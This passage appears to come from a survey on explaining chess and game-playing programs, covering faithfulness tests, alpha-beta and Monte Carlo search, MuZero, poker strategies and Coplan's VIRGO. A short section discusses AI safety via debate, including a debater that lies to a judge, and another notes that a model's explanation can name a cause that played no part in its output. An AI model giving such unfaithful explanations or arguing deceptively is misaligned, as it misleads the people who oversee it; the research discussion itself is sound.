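The explanation that cites a1 and c1 is right in three of the four cases. It fails when c1 rises to +0.7, because the search then checks c2, whose value of +0.5 is still below A's +0.6. To cover this case, the explanation would need to add that the search checks c2 whenever c1 fails to refute C. c2 is still not a cause of the actual choice, because the program never evaluated it.

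The explanation that cites b3 scores 50 per cent, which overstates its faithfulness. Its one success is a case where it predicts no change, and an explanation that cited any irrelevant leaf would have done as well. Accuracy therefore means little unless enough of the interventions should change the move. Accuracy also depends on how the replacement scores are chosen. If c1 almost never rose above +0.6, the explanation that cites a1 and c1 would score nearly 100 per cent. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs.

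Finding the map τ is easy for a search program, whose code stores the score of a1 in a known place. Neural networks usually spread a quantity over many neurons, so researchers have to look for the map. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of shapes either both match or both differ. Researchers could not assign the two steps of checking whether each pair matches to separate groups of neurons. They found both steps after rotating the coordinates used to describe the neurons' activity.

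A search for maps can also succeed too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map makes them match, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They then tested language models with random settings against an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. With a sufficiently flexible map, accuracy reached 100 per cent, even though the models had learned nothing and the match came from the map. Allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, avoids this result but assumes that networks store information in a simple form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. High accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation of a search program than for one of a neural network, unless the network's map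 is simple too.

### What a short explanation can leave out

A complete log of the run would be perfectly faithful but too long for anyone to read. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. Under the paper's formal definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

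Geiger and colleagues show that every simplification of the kind they study combines three operations. One can drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of a variable. The small tree allows all three:

- "A beat C because a1 scored above c1" drops a2. This is harmless as long as a2 keeps its score of +0.9. If it fell to +0.3, the program would play C, and the explanation would miss the change.
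- "B has a reply that refutes it" merges b1, b2 and b3 into a single variable. A learner who wants to know whether B is playable needs no more, but someone who wants to know where the search stopped does.
- "b2 scored no higher than A" merges all scores for b2 up to +0.6. The search would have dropped B at b2 for any of them.

Leaving out the exact score makes the explanation of B better. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests it would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, "the program dropped B because b2 scored −2.0" suggests that −1.0 might have been acceptable.

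Any of these omissions can make the explanation wrong for some other position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs, while a faithful one may be too large to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn". An explanation simpler than the process it describes loses information, so some input will reveal the difference. They suggest asking instead how faithful an explanation is, and for which systems and inputs.

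One answer is to find the cases in which an explanation never fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) does this by looking for sets of inputs on which every interchange intervention succeeds. In the small tree, with the other scores fixed and ties ignored, the explanation "the program plays A if a1 is above c1, otherwise C" is right for every value of a1 as long as c1 is between −2.0 and +0.5. Giving this range is more informative than saying "right in three cases out of four", because the reader then knows when to trust the explanation.

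How faithful an explanation must be should also depend on what it is for. Measuring its average error over many positions may be good enough for a learner, who loses little from an occasional wrong prediction. A developer looking for rare failures would do better to measure its worst-case error. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of measure open for this reason, and note that safety may require perfect faithfulness for some inputs but not for others.

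A less accurate explanation can even be preferable. As a shortcut, Stockfish assumes that passing is worse than any real move, but this fails in a few positions, mostly endgames. It is therefore not quite true that Stockfish chooses by minimax, and an exact account would have to include the exceptions. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler account may still explain more. Judged by its standard, the exceptions are errors, whereas the exact account treats them as part of the method.

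### Justifying a move without describing the computation

A student who asks why a move is good may not care how the program found it. Suppose the move forces checkmate in three. A proof gives a continuation for every defence, and anyone can check it on a board. If the defender had 35 replies to each of the first two moves, there would be 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines to check, though a mating attack usually leaves far fewer. The proof is equally valid whether the program found the mate by searching, looked it up in a table or picked the move at random. So a justification can be sound without describing the computation that produced the move.

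Das and Chernova's program aims to give students rationales rather than explanations. In this distinction, which they adopt from earlier work, explanations expose a system's inner workings, while rationales give reasons that non-experts can follow without literally exposing those workings. Some of the program's reasons come from outside the engine's evaluation, but that does not matter by the standard for rationales.

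The argument is strongest for forced mates, which the rules alone decide. Few moves can be proved this way. The case for A over C is that best play leads to +0.6 after A and only +0.4 after C, and those numbers come from the evaluation function. If the +0.6 results from a fault in that function, it doesn't justify choosing A. So even a student who cares only about the game relies on part of the computation.

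An auditor needs more, because they want to know what the program will do in untried positions. In the earlier case, the evaluation function scores b2 at −2.0 by mistake. Suppose b2 really leaves the program 2.5 pawns ahead. Citing b3 justifies rejecting B but hides the fault. In a similar position without b3, B would be worth +2.5, and the program would still reject it for a move worth +0.6. An auditor who knew that the search had stopped at b2 would have a reason to check that score.

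The mating move can mislead an auditor in the same way. A program that uses Monte Carlo tree search might have played it because the search visited it most often, without ever having found the mate. The auditor could test this by adding an enemy piece that prevents the mate. If the program still plays the move, its choice may never have depended on the mate. The student's proof was valid for the original position, but it didn't show whether the program's choice depended on the mate.

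An auditor also has to ask where an explanation came from. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model's explanation can pass every test of its wording and its predictions even if the cause it names played no part in producing the explanation. For example, a commentary program without access to the search log could always name the opponent's strongest reply as the reason for rejecting a move. For B it would name b2, correctly, because the search stopped there. But if the search had tried b3 before b2, it would have stopped at b3, and the program would still have named b2.

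## What can a search say about the moves it rejected?

After the alpha-beta search of the small tree, an answer to "Why not B?" can use the upper bound of −2.0 for B and the refutation b2. A good short explanation is "B is worth at most −2.0 because of b2, and A is worth +0.6." This explanation is also faithful, because the search dropped B by comparing −2.0 with +0.6.

The bounds are less useful for comparing two rejected moves. The search left C with an upper bound of +0.4 and B with one of −2.0. C is the second-best move in this tree, but the bounds don't establish that, because the search never examined c2. If c2 had scored −5.0, C would have been the worst of the three moves, and the search would have run identically. The result also depends on search order, since a program that took C first would have examined both replies and found that C was worth exactly +0.4. Some programs record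 only that a rejected move failed to beat +0.6, so their records don't distinguish a blunder from a near miss.

In a deeper search, a refutation depends on many lines. To show that b2 refutes B, the search needs only one good move for the opponent at each turn, but it must cover every move the program could make in between. In the earlier example, with ten moves in every position and a depth of six plies, five plies remain after B. The program moves in two of them, so the bound on B depends on 10 × 10 = 100 leaves. With perfect ordering, the nine rejected moves use 900 of the 1,999 leaves, and the chosen move uses the other 1,099. An engine that displays a refutation usually shows only one of the hundred lines, so a learner who thinks of a different answer to b2 can't tell from that line why it fails.

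### Asking for several lines

Chess engines have a setting, usually called multi-PV, that gives a full score and an expected line for several moves. Engines commonly do this by finding the best move, setting it aside and searching the remaining moves again. On the small tree, the second search no longer compares moves with A's +0.6, so it also examines b3 and c2. The engine then reports A at +0.6, C at +0.4 and B at −2.0.

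These scores come from a different run. The multi-PV search examined seven leaves and the original search five, so "the program considered b3" is true only of the multi-PV search. Searching extra lines also takes time, so with a fixed time for the move, the engine will probably search fewer plies and may even prefer another move. Multi-PV is therefore a good way to compare the moves, as far as the evaluation can be trusted, but it is weaker evidence about why the original run dropped B.

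### Depth, stored positions, time and threads

Every score comes from a search of a certain depth. Suppose the program first searches the small tree to one ply and evaluates the positions right after A, B and C at +0.5, +2.0 and +0.3, so it prefers B. At two plies it reaches b2 and switches to A. The best answer to "Why not B?" is then that B was the program's first choice until the search reached b2. Engines normally print their preferred move as they deepen the search, so this history is easy to keep. But the depth printed beside the chosen move may not apply to the others, because engines search unpromising moves less deeply.

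A score in the table of stored positions may date from the program's previous turn. If the table already holds −2.0 for the position after b2, the program rejects B almost at once, and the evidence for that score is in the earlier search. Two copies of an engine can therefore choose different moves in the same position if their tables differ, and loading the position into a freshly started engine does not repeat the run that produced the move.

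The time limit can also determine which move a program plays. A program that ran out of time after the first ply would have played B, but with a little more time it would have played A. The time limit therefore passes the but-for test, although it has nothing to do with the merits of either move.

Strong engines also divide the search among several threads that run at the same time and share one table. Small differences in timing determine which thread stores a score first, which affects what the others find there. Two runs from the same start can therefore search different positions and sometimes choose different moves. This makes it harder to test an explanation by changing a score and searching again. If the unaltered engine plays A in nine runs out of ten, a single B after the change proves little. Woodward's definition of a cause allows for this because it includes changes in the probabilities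 of an outcome, but the tester has to run both versions many times and compare how often each move appears. A single thread, an empty table and a fixed number of positions usually make a run repeatable, but the program that played the game probably used none of these settings.

### Forced wins

A forced win is proved from the rules, not from the program's evaluation of positions, so search time and depth affect only whether the program finds it. Once a program has proved that A wins, it can answer "Why not B?" without searching B, because no result is better than a win.

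Monte Carlo searches must store extra information to distinguish proven results from estimates. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes an explainer built for Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. Its search can store the worst and best results still possible after each move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. When the two are equal, the search has proved the move's result.

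Their examples show how far an average can be from a proven result. In a Connect Four position, the search had tried column C five times, averaging +0.20, and column A ten times, averaging 0.00. Column C had the higher average, but the search had proved that this move loses. In Breakthrough, a game in which the players race their pieces across the board, the search had proved that the chosen move wins. Its average was only 0.46, which the explainer's formula would convert to a winning probability of 73 per cent. An average can differ from the proven result because it includes simulations run before the search found the proof.

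The explainer's wording doesn't always make the difference clear. In a Gomoku position, where the aim is to place five stones in a row, the explainer described 89 of the 221 available moves as a "highly likely win". One of them, M14, had an estimated winning probability of 100 per cent. The search ran 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them on the move it chose, which left about 16 on average for each of the others. A 100 per cent estimate from so few simulations is weak evidence, but a player could easily mistake it for proof.

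### A move with more visits and a lower average

Because a Monte Carlo search normally ends with the most visited move, it can reject a move that has a higher average than the one it plays. Suppose move A has 700 visits, an average value of 0.52 and a network probability of 0.80. Move B has 60 visits, an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.05. Thirty other moves share the remaining probability and have no visits yet, so the total is 760. With c = 1.5, the selection rule gives:

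- A: 0.52 + 1.5 × 0.80 × √760 / 701 ≈ 0.567
- B: 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.05 × √760 / 61 ≈ 0.584

The next simulation goes to B. If time runs out first, the program plays A.

The explanation "The program played A because A had the higher value" is then false. A had more visits largely because the network gave it sixteen times B's probability, which sent the early simulations to A. B's average was higher by the end, but the search stopped before B could catch up in visits. If the network's two probabilities had been swapped and the averages had stayed the same, B would have had more visits and the program would have played it. B isn't necessarily the better move, though, because its average comes from only 60 simulations and might fall with more.

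We can estimate how much longer the search would have needed. Suppose the averages stay at 0.52 and 0.55. Each simulation goes to the move with the higher selection score, so over time the two scores stay close together. When A and B have equal visits, about N/2 each, the difference between their exploration terms must therefore equal the difference between their averages:

1.5 × (0.80 − 0.05) × √N / (N/2) = 0.03

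This gives √N = 75, or N = 5,625. The program would play B in a longer search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that 800 simulations of a Go position took its program about a tenth of a second. At that speed, 4,865 further simulations would take about 0.6 seconds, so the time limit and the network are both causes of the move.

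Kowalski and colleagues found a real case in Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a game played on nine small boards, where their program played a move with 4,922 visits although another move had a winning probability 0.02 percentage points higher. The explainer correctly reported that the program had not chosen by winning probability and that the other move had fewer visits.

Its explanation of the Gomoku move is harder to check. That search also used a second kind of average, which scores a move by the results of all simulations that included it, not only those that began with it. The explainer attributed the choice to this second average, on which M14 scored slightly lower than the chosen move. But the second average affects which moves the search visits from the start, so testing whether it made the difference would require running the search without it. Kowalski and colleagues present their examples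 as a proof of concept and include no such test.

### Putting questions to the tree

A tree with thousands of positions is too large to read, so several groups have built programs that look up the answer to a question in it. Most of this work concerns planning rather than games. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, explain a Monte Carlo search that assigns passengers to vehicles. A dispatcher fills in a template such as "Why wasn't this passenger assigned to that vehicle?" The explainer translates it into formulas of computation tree logic, a language for statements about branching futures. One of these formulas is

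AG(occupancy ≤ capacity)

where A means "on every branch" and G means "at every point along it". The explainer checks the formula at each position in the tree, then reports how often it fails and by how much. For a rejected vehicle, it looks first for broken constraints, such as too many passengers, and then for delays. In chess, the same method could establish that on every branch after B the program loses its queen within four plies.

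"Every branch" covers only the branches that the search has visited. After the alpha-beta search of the small tree, a statement about every reply to B would not cover b3, which the search did not visit. A Monte Carlo tree has the same gaps, and they are largest under the rejected moves that people ask about, because the search gives unpromising moves few visits.

An and colleagues deal with this by running more simulations below the rejected move once the dispatcher asks about it. In the worked example, giving B another 640 simulations to match A's 700 would make the comparison fairer, but the program chose A without those simulations. A faithful answer would have to distinguish the results available when the program chose from those added after the question, for instance by giving B's average at both 60 and 700 visits.

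In a survey, 82 participants preferred the explanations to a map of the vehicles and to a display of the tree. They also rated how well each type of answer conveyed the planner's accuracy. Answers that used extra search scored highest, at 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for other "why not" answers and 3.96 for answers about the recommended plan. The differences are small, but they suggest that people do not rate an explanation lower for using evidence the planner never had. Nobody tested whether the participants could predict what the planner would do.

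Later versions accept questions in ordinary language. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to sort each question about a plan into one of 26 types and write the matching logic. Ordinary code then evaluates the logic on the tree, and the language model turns the result into an answer. On an automatic test of factual consistency with 620 prepared questions, the system scored 72 per cent with GPT-4 and 68 per cent with Llama 3.1. On their own, GPT-4o scored 42 per cent and Llama 3.1 scored 26 per cent. The researchers wrote the reference answers themselves, so the scores measure agreement with those answers. The test did not check whether changing the search would change the plan.

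In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) leave out the logic and have a language model answer questions from the recorded statistics. They tested this on FrozenLake, a small puzzle in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The answers to 15 of 21 questions contained all the key facts the researchers looked for, such as the action the agent chose and the risk involved.

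The sample answer in the paper shows why this is a weak test, since an answer can quote numbers from the tree and still be wrong about how they affected the choice. According to the answer, the agent moved left because left had the highest average value, −0.733, and rejected moving right because of a high risk of 60.0 per cent. But the risk of moving left was 58.4 per cent. The paper describes a search that works with visits and values, so the risk would affect the choice only through the values. The answer also appears to give two different risks for moving down, 34.1 and 78.4 per cent. Lu and colleagues themselves criticise it for discussing only two alternatives without explaining why it leaves out the rest.

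### Lines from a learned model

All the searches so far use the rules of the game to work out what each move leads to. MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, is a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model to do this instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the source of the search model as the key difference between the two programs, and warns that a learned model can be biased. MuZero uses three functions:

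- s = h(o) turns the observed position o, with some of its history, into a list of numbers s, called the hidden state.
- (r, s′) = g(s, a) predicts the reward r and the next hidden state s′ after a move a.
- (p, v) = f(s) gives the move probabilities and the value, as in AlphaZero.

MuZero's training requires the hidden state s only to be useful for predicting rewards, values and moves, so s need not describe the board. MuZero checks that moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, and it may continue a line after the game has ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. MuZero played chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero, and Go slightly better.

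MuZero's searches do include illegal moves. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board. One Gomoku search tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point, and a line in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these states were blurred, but the value estimates were more reliable. The program still estimated that Black had won after White's impossible win, and in a larger sample the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

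The model's errors grew as it predicted further ahead, but longer searches still improved the program's play in Go and Gomoku. Guei and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since in Go the values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaging did not help in two of the three Atari video games they tested, where the program played worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

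An explanation of why such a program rejected B can be faithful to the computation but false about the game. Suppose B's average fell because many simulations went through a reply that the rules forbid. A correct account of the computation has to include that reply, but a chess coach would have to leave it out. The illegal reply is easy to detect, because the search stores each move and anyone can replay the line on a real board. It is harder to know what position the program represented after that reply, because a second network decodes the picture of the board, and a blurred picture could be the fault of either the decoder or the model.

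### Can one line stand for the whole tree?

The bound on B in the six-ply example depends on 100 leaves, but a person will want to see one line. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an argument for when one line is enough. It proposes having two AI systems argue for their answers before a human judge, and uses Go to explain why this might work. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show its best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

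This works because of what the players leave out. If either side had a better move at some point, a perfect player would have chosen it. The line they actually play therefore ends with the result that the whole tree would give. In symbols, the claim that the first player wins has the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

which means that there is a move x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a move x₂, and so on, for which the judge H finds that the first player has won. The judge checks only the finished line, and the opponent's efforts take the place of checking every reply. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect players, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation could settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

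They also tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a network that saw only those pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent with six pixels chosen by the players, if the lying player had to name a digit in advance. If that player could change its digit, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent. So evidence chosen by opponents can be much better than a random sample, at least in this simple game, and it helps if each side commits to a claim.

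The argument fails in several ways when used to explain a rejected move. Most importantly, the players may not be good enough. If the side defending B overlooks a saving move after b2, the line makes B look worse than it is, and nothing in the line reveals the mistake. Irving and colleagues want the players evenly matched, so that each can refute the other's lies, and suggest using the same network for both. But two copies of one network will tend to overlook the same moves.

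A line may also be too short to settle the question. Irving and colleagues describe a small tree that is worth 5 to the maximising player, but only because of a leaf three moves away. If the players can make only two moves, the maximising player cannot prove this value, but can show that two moves are not enough by steering towards the leaf and stopping. Similarly, a program asked "Why not B?" could answer that B leads to positions it cannot resolve, which would often be more accurate than giving a score.

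Longer lines are harder to interpret. An amateur can see who won a game of Go, but not which moves were mistakes. If B loses after 200 further moves, the decisive error might have come at the 50th of them, in which case the loss is little evidence about B.

Perfect play can also require far too much computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original scheme relies on an honest player who can simulate exponentially many steps, and they design debates in which a polynomial number is enough. It is still an assumption that success in a debate shows honesty at all. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, lists this assumption among four claims that must hold before debate could support an argument that a system is safe.

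Even a perfect line of play from the rejected move B shows only what would happen in the game, not why AlphaZero rejected it. Two copies of AlphaZero that play on from B run new searches, and they may find a refutation that did not influence the original choice.

### Moves chosen by a random draw

Sometimes a program plays a particular move because of a random number. In its training games, AlphaZero chooses moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visit counts, so in the worked example it would play A with probability 700/760, or 92 per cent, and B otherwise. If it plays B, the visit counts explain why that move was unlikely, but only the random draw explains why it was chosen this time.

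In games with hidden information, such as poker, good players need to randomise. A player who bet only with strong hands would give them away, and opponents would soon catch one who always bluffed. A program might therefore bluff with a certain hand 30 per cent of the time. The explanation for that frequency lies in what opponents could exploit, but the program makes a particular bluff because the random number fell in the 30 per cent assigned to bluffing. With the same cards and the same strategy, another draw could have produced a fold.

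Many poker programs work out their strategies by counterfactual regret minimisation, whose name suggests that it might supply explanations. The method plays the game against itself over many rounds and calculates a counterfactual value for each action a at each decision point I:

v(I, a) = Σ r(h) · u(h, a)

The sum runs over all the situations h that the player cannot tell apart at I, which differ in the cards the opponent may hold. The term u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking action a in situation h and following the current strategy from then on. The term r(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions would lead to h if the player had always acted to reach it, and this assumption about the player's earlier actions is the only counterfactual in the definition.

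For example, suppose the opponent has either a strong hand, with r = 0.2, or a bluff, with r = 0.1. Calling loses 2 chips against the strong hand and wins 3 against the bluff, while folding always loses 1. The counterfactual value of calling is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.1, and that of folding is 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. The regret for calling is its value minus the current strategy's value. The method adds up these regrets over the rounds and shifts the strategy towards actions with positive totals. The program then plays the average of the strategies from all the rounds.

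A counterfactual value is therefore an expected payoff with unusual weights. It does not identify anything that would have changed the program's action. It also cannot explain why a program that randomises between two actions picked one over the other on a given occasion, because a player has reason to mix two actions only if neither is better. When a finished strategy sometimes calls and sometimes folds, the two actions have almost the same counterfactual value.

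## How can a program find out what a move achieves?

A player can learn from a search that move A is worth 0.2 pawns more than C, or that b2 refutes B, but not what A accomplishes. A program can find this out by comparing what follows a move with what would follow without it. The oldest method described here does so by searching two lines of play side by side.

### Leaving a move out

In his University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Experimental and theoretical validation of a new search algorithm*, Kevin Coplan (1983) set out to find the "causal motivations" for moves in a chess search. He first built VIRGO, a chess machine with about 500 integrated circuits. It examined about 90,000 positions a second, looking only for wins of material and for checkmate. He tested it on 30 positions from a published collection, and it found the book's first move in 20 of them. It took an average of an hour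 and 48 minutes per position.

VIRGO finds a score by testing whether White can gain more than a certain number of points, on the usual scale of piece values, and then raising or lowering the target depending on the result. For any given target, a move either succeeds or fails. Coplan notes that printing all the lines behind the result would not help anyone, because there may be thousands.

His alternative, the alternating search routine, reduces the tree to two lines:

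1. Take the position after the move and the opponent's reply (the full line) and the position before the move (the short line).
2. Ask VIRGO for White's successful move in the full line, and play it in the short line too.
3. If it fails in the short line, ask VIRGO for the black reply that defeats it, and try that reply in the full line.
4. If the reply is legal in the full line but fails there, ask VIRGO for White's answer, try that in the short line, and continue to alternate.

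The routine stops when a move is legal in one line and illegal in the other, or when the same move reaches the target in only one of them. Whatever causes this difference is what the omitted move achieved. The routine also stops if a move reaches the target in both lines, but then it has found no difference.

Coplan illustrates the method with a checkmate in four moves. In chess notation, K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, a letter and a number give the square, x marks a capture and + a check. The solution is:

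1.Bg5 Rf7 2.Bf4 Nc6 3.Bd2 (any move) 4.Bc3 mate

White's bishop threatens mate with each of its first three moves. From f4 it threatens to mate on e5, and from d2 it threatens to mate on c3. A student who sees this solution will wonder why the bishop does not go to f4 or d2 immediately.

To explain 1.Bg5, the routine leaves it out and plays 1.Bf4 immediately. Black then has a good reply, 1...Nf7. The routine tries the same knight move in the full line, after 1.Bg5 Rf7 2.Bf4, but it is illegal because Black's own rook stands on f7. So 1.Bg5 lures the rook to f7, where it blocks the knight's defensive move.

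The comparison for 2.Bf4 takes longer, because the first defence that works in the short line is also legal in the full line.

| Step | Full line | Short line |
|---|---|---|
| Starting moves | 1.Bg5 Rf7 2.Bf4 Nc6 3.Bd2 | 1.Bg5 Rf7 2.Bd2 |
| Black's defence, found in the short line | 3...Rc7 is legal | 2...Rc7 |
| White's answer, found in the full line | 4.Bc3 mate | 3.Bc3 |
| Black's defence, found in the short line | 4...Rxc3 is illegal, because the knight on c6 is in the way | 3...Rxc3 |

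White therefore needs 2.Bf4 to draw the knight to c6, where it blocks the rook's path to c3.

In another of Coplan's examples, the effect of a move appears much later. White captures a bishop on h7, and a black rook recaptures from h8, where it was guarding a second rook on d8. Five moves later, White captures on d8. Without the capture on h7, the first rook would still be on h8 and could take back. Chess players call the first rook overloaded because it has two defensive duties and cannot perform both. A player who looked only one or two moves ahead would not see why the capture on h7 was necessary.

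Each comparison uses a particular foil, the same plan with one step missing. The mate in four shows that 1.Bf4 is too early, but not that 1.Bg5 is the only winning first move.

### Threats and the dummy move

A threat is what a player would do next if the opponent did nothing about it. VIRGO finds threats with a dummy move, which passes the turn without changing the board. If White has a successful move after Black's dummy move, White's previous move contained a threat.

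VIRGO uses dummy moves both to choose moves and to explain them. It examines captures first, then moves that contain a one-move threat, and then moves that contain a two-move threat. It drops any attacking move that neither captures anything useful nor passes one of the threat tests. "This move contains a threat" can therefore faithfully explain why VIRGO considered a quiet move, because VIRGO would have dropped the move if it had failed those tests.

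Coplan's explanation programs, which ran on a mainframe connected to VIRGO, made further use of the dummy move. They ran the alternating search between several pairs of positions, and each pair could reveal different motifs, the named patterns chess players use to describe tactics.

| Positions compared | What the comparison can show | Motifs |
|---|---|---|
| After the move and Black's reply; before the move | What White gained by provoking the reply | Decoy, overload |
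| After Black passes; after each possible reply | Which replies stop the threat, and what they cost | Fork, pin, skewer |
| After Black passes; after Black's actual reply | How the reply meets the threat | Guarding a piece, moving it away, capturing the attacker |
| After the move, with Black passing; before the move | What the move made possible | Discovery, in which a piece moves out of another's way |

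### From two lines to a motif

The routine produces a trace, which records the two lines and the move that ended the comparison. Coplan's programs turn a trace into English by comparing it with templates, one for each motif. Each template lists the conditions that the trace must meet.

In Coplan's example of a decoy, White offers a bishop on b5, the black queen takes it, and two moves later a white knight captures the queen. VIRGO's target is seven points. The routine compares this line with one in which White never offers the bishop. In both lines the knight eventually goes to b5. In the full line it captures the queen there and White is 8 points ahead, while in the short line the queen is elsewhere and White is 1 point behind. The decoy template requires that:

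- Black's reply either wins back enough material to defeat White's plan for the moment or captures the piece that made a threat.
- The move that ends the comparison is White's.
- That move captures the piece with which Black replied.
- The same move to the same square reaches the target in one line only.
- Adding the value of the captured piece to White's score in the short line would reach the target.

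The last condition keeps the program from reporting a decoy when White's plan failed for some other reason. Here, adding 9 for the queen to White's −1 in the short line gives 8, which is above 7, so the missing queen is enough to account for the failure.

A single trace can still miss a move's purpose. In one position, White gives up a rook with 2.Rxb8+ to draw the black king to b8, where a knight can attack it and another piece at once. Without the rook move, Black has two good answers to the knight's attack, Rxb3 and Qd8. VIRGO finds Rxb3 first, but when the routine tries it in the full line, the move is illegal because White has already captured the rook that would make it. This is a true consequence of 2.Rxb8+, but it doesn't involve the king. If the routine tries Qd8 instead, the knight can capture on b8 in both lines but takes the king only in the full line, which shows that the rook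 sacrifice is a decoy.

If the routine followed only one successful move at each point, the explanation would depend on the order of the search, as with b2 and b3 in the small tree. Coplan therefore let it follow several, up to a fixed limit to save time.

The trace that reveals the decoy also contains an illegal move, Black's Qd8, which ignores a check. VIRGO allowed it because Coplan had simplified the rules so that players could leave a king in check and lose it to an ordinary capture. The simplification does not interfere with detecting the fork, but nobody should present the trace to a student as a possible game.

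### What the traces prove about the position and about VIRGO

When a comparison ends because a move is illegal, anyone can check this on a board. The other links depend on VIRGO's search, which judged moves by material and was limited in depth. In the mate in four, a student could verify by hand that 1...Nf7 defends after 1.Bf4, but a claim that White wins three points is only as reliable as the search that produced it. VIRGO failed three of its 30 test positions because they were endgames whose point its tactical analysis could not detect, and comparing two lines cannot reveal a purpose that the program cannot detect in either.

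The traces are weaker evidence about why VIRGO chose a move, because the explanation programs start new searches after it has chosen. These searches use the same target and search settings, so their results are a better guide to the original run than another engine's analysis would be. But VIRGO stops at the first move that reaches the target. If it tried 1.Bg5 before 1.Bf4, it would have accepted 1.Bg5 without searching 1.Bf4, so the failure of 1.Bf4 would have played no part in its choice.

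To accept 1.Bg5, VIRGO has to find that Black's defences fail, and its circuits reject any move to a square that already holds a piece of the same colour. The rook on f7 would therefore keep the knight's defence out of the original search as well. Although VIRGO has no stored quantity for "luring the rook", "the rook blocks the knight on f7" describes something that affects its computation. One could test this by altering the circuit to allow the knight's move despite the rook, and checking whether VIRGO still accepted 1.Bg5.

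### Causal models of the game itself

Coplan's method needs a machine that can search from any position. Many game-playing agents cannot do this because they have no model of what their actions lead to. They have learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation, an approach called model-free reinforcement learning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) gave such agents a separate causal model of the game and used it to construct explanations.

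Their main example is StarCraft II, a war game in which players construct buildings, train armies and fight in real time. They used a reduced version with four actions and nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units. Their action influence model is a structural causal model whose equations also depend on the action. For example, the equation for the size of the army when the agent trains soldiers has the form

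army size = F_train(supply depots, barracks)

Supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army through this equation only if the agent takes the training action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) notes that the whole model can be seen as a collection of causal models, one for each action.

People have to draw the arrows that show which variables affect which. Madumal and colleagues consider this much easier than learning a full model of the game. A regression program then estimates the equations from the agent's recorded experience during training. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The program uses the record to update only the equations for the action taken.

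To answer "Why did you do that?", the explainer follows the arrows from the action until it reaches the variables that bring rewards. It reports only the first and last links, since the full chain could overwhelm the listener. To answer "Why not the other action?", it uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which the other action would be best, then reports how the actual conditions differ.

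Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot and 2 barracks. For the case where barracks would be the better choice, the model gives the same numbers except with 3 supply depots. The explainer contrasts the two depot counts and generates the explanation that the agent built a supply depot to have more of them, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

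This answer might be good advice about StarCraft II if the arrows and equations are right, but it is not evidence about the agent's computation. Given the same state and action, the explainer would produce the same sentence even if the agent had built the depot because of a bug. Madumal and colleagues say they explain behaviour by how actions influence the environment, and a model of the environment can show what an action is good for without showing what made the agent take it.

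The example implies that the agent would build barracks if it had three supply depots. One could test this prediction by putting the agent in that situation, but the number three comes from the fitted equations, not from running the agent there.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations can predict the agent's actions. Their program calculates how much each equation would change its variable, then predicts the action associated with the largest change. This prediction could easily be wrong if the agent chose actions for some other reason. They judged the models accurate enough across six test environments, but *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a review, criticises the equations for poor prediction and notes that people had to build the causal model by hand. In a study with 120 participants, people who saw the causal explanations predicted the agents' actions better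 than those who saw baseline explanations. The causal explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust.

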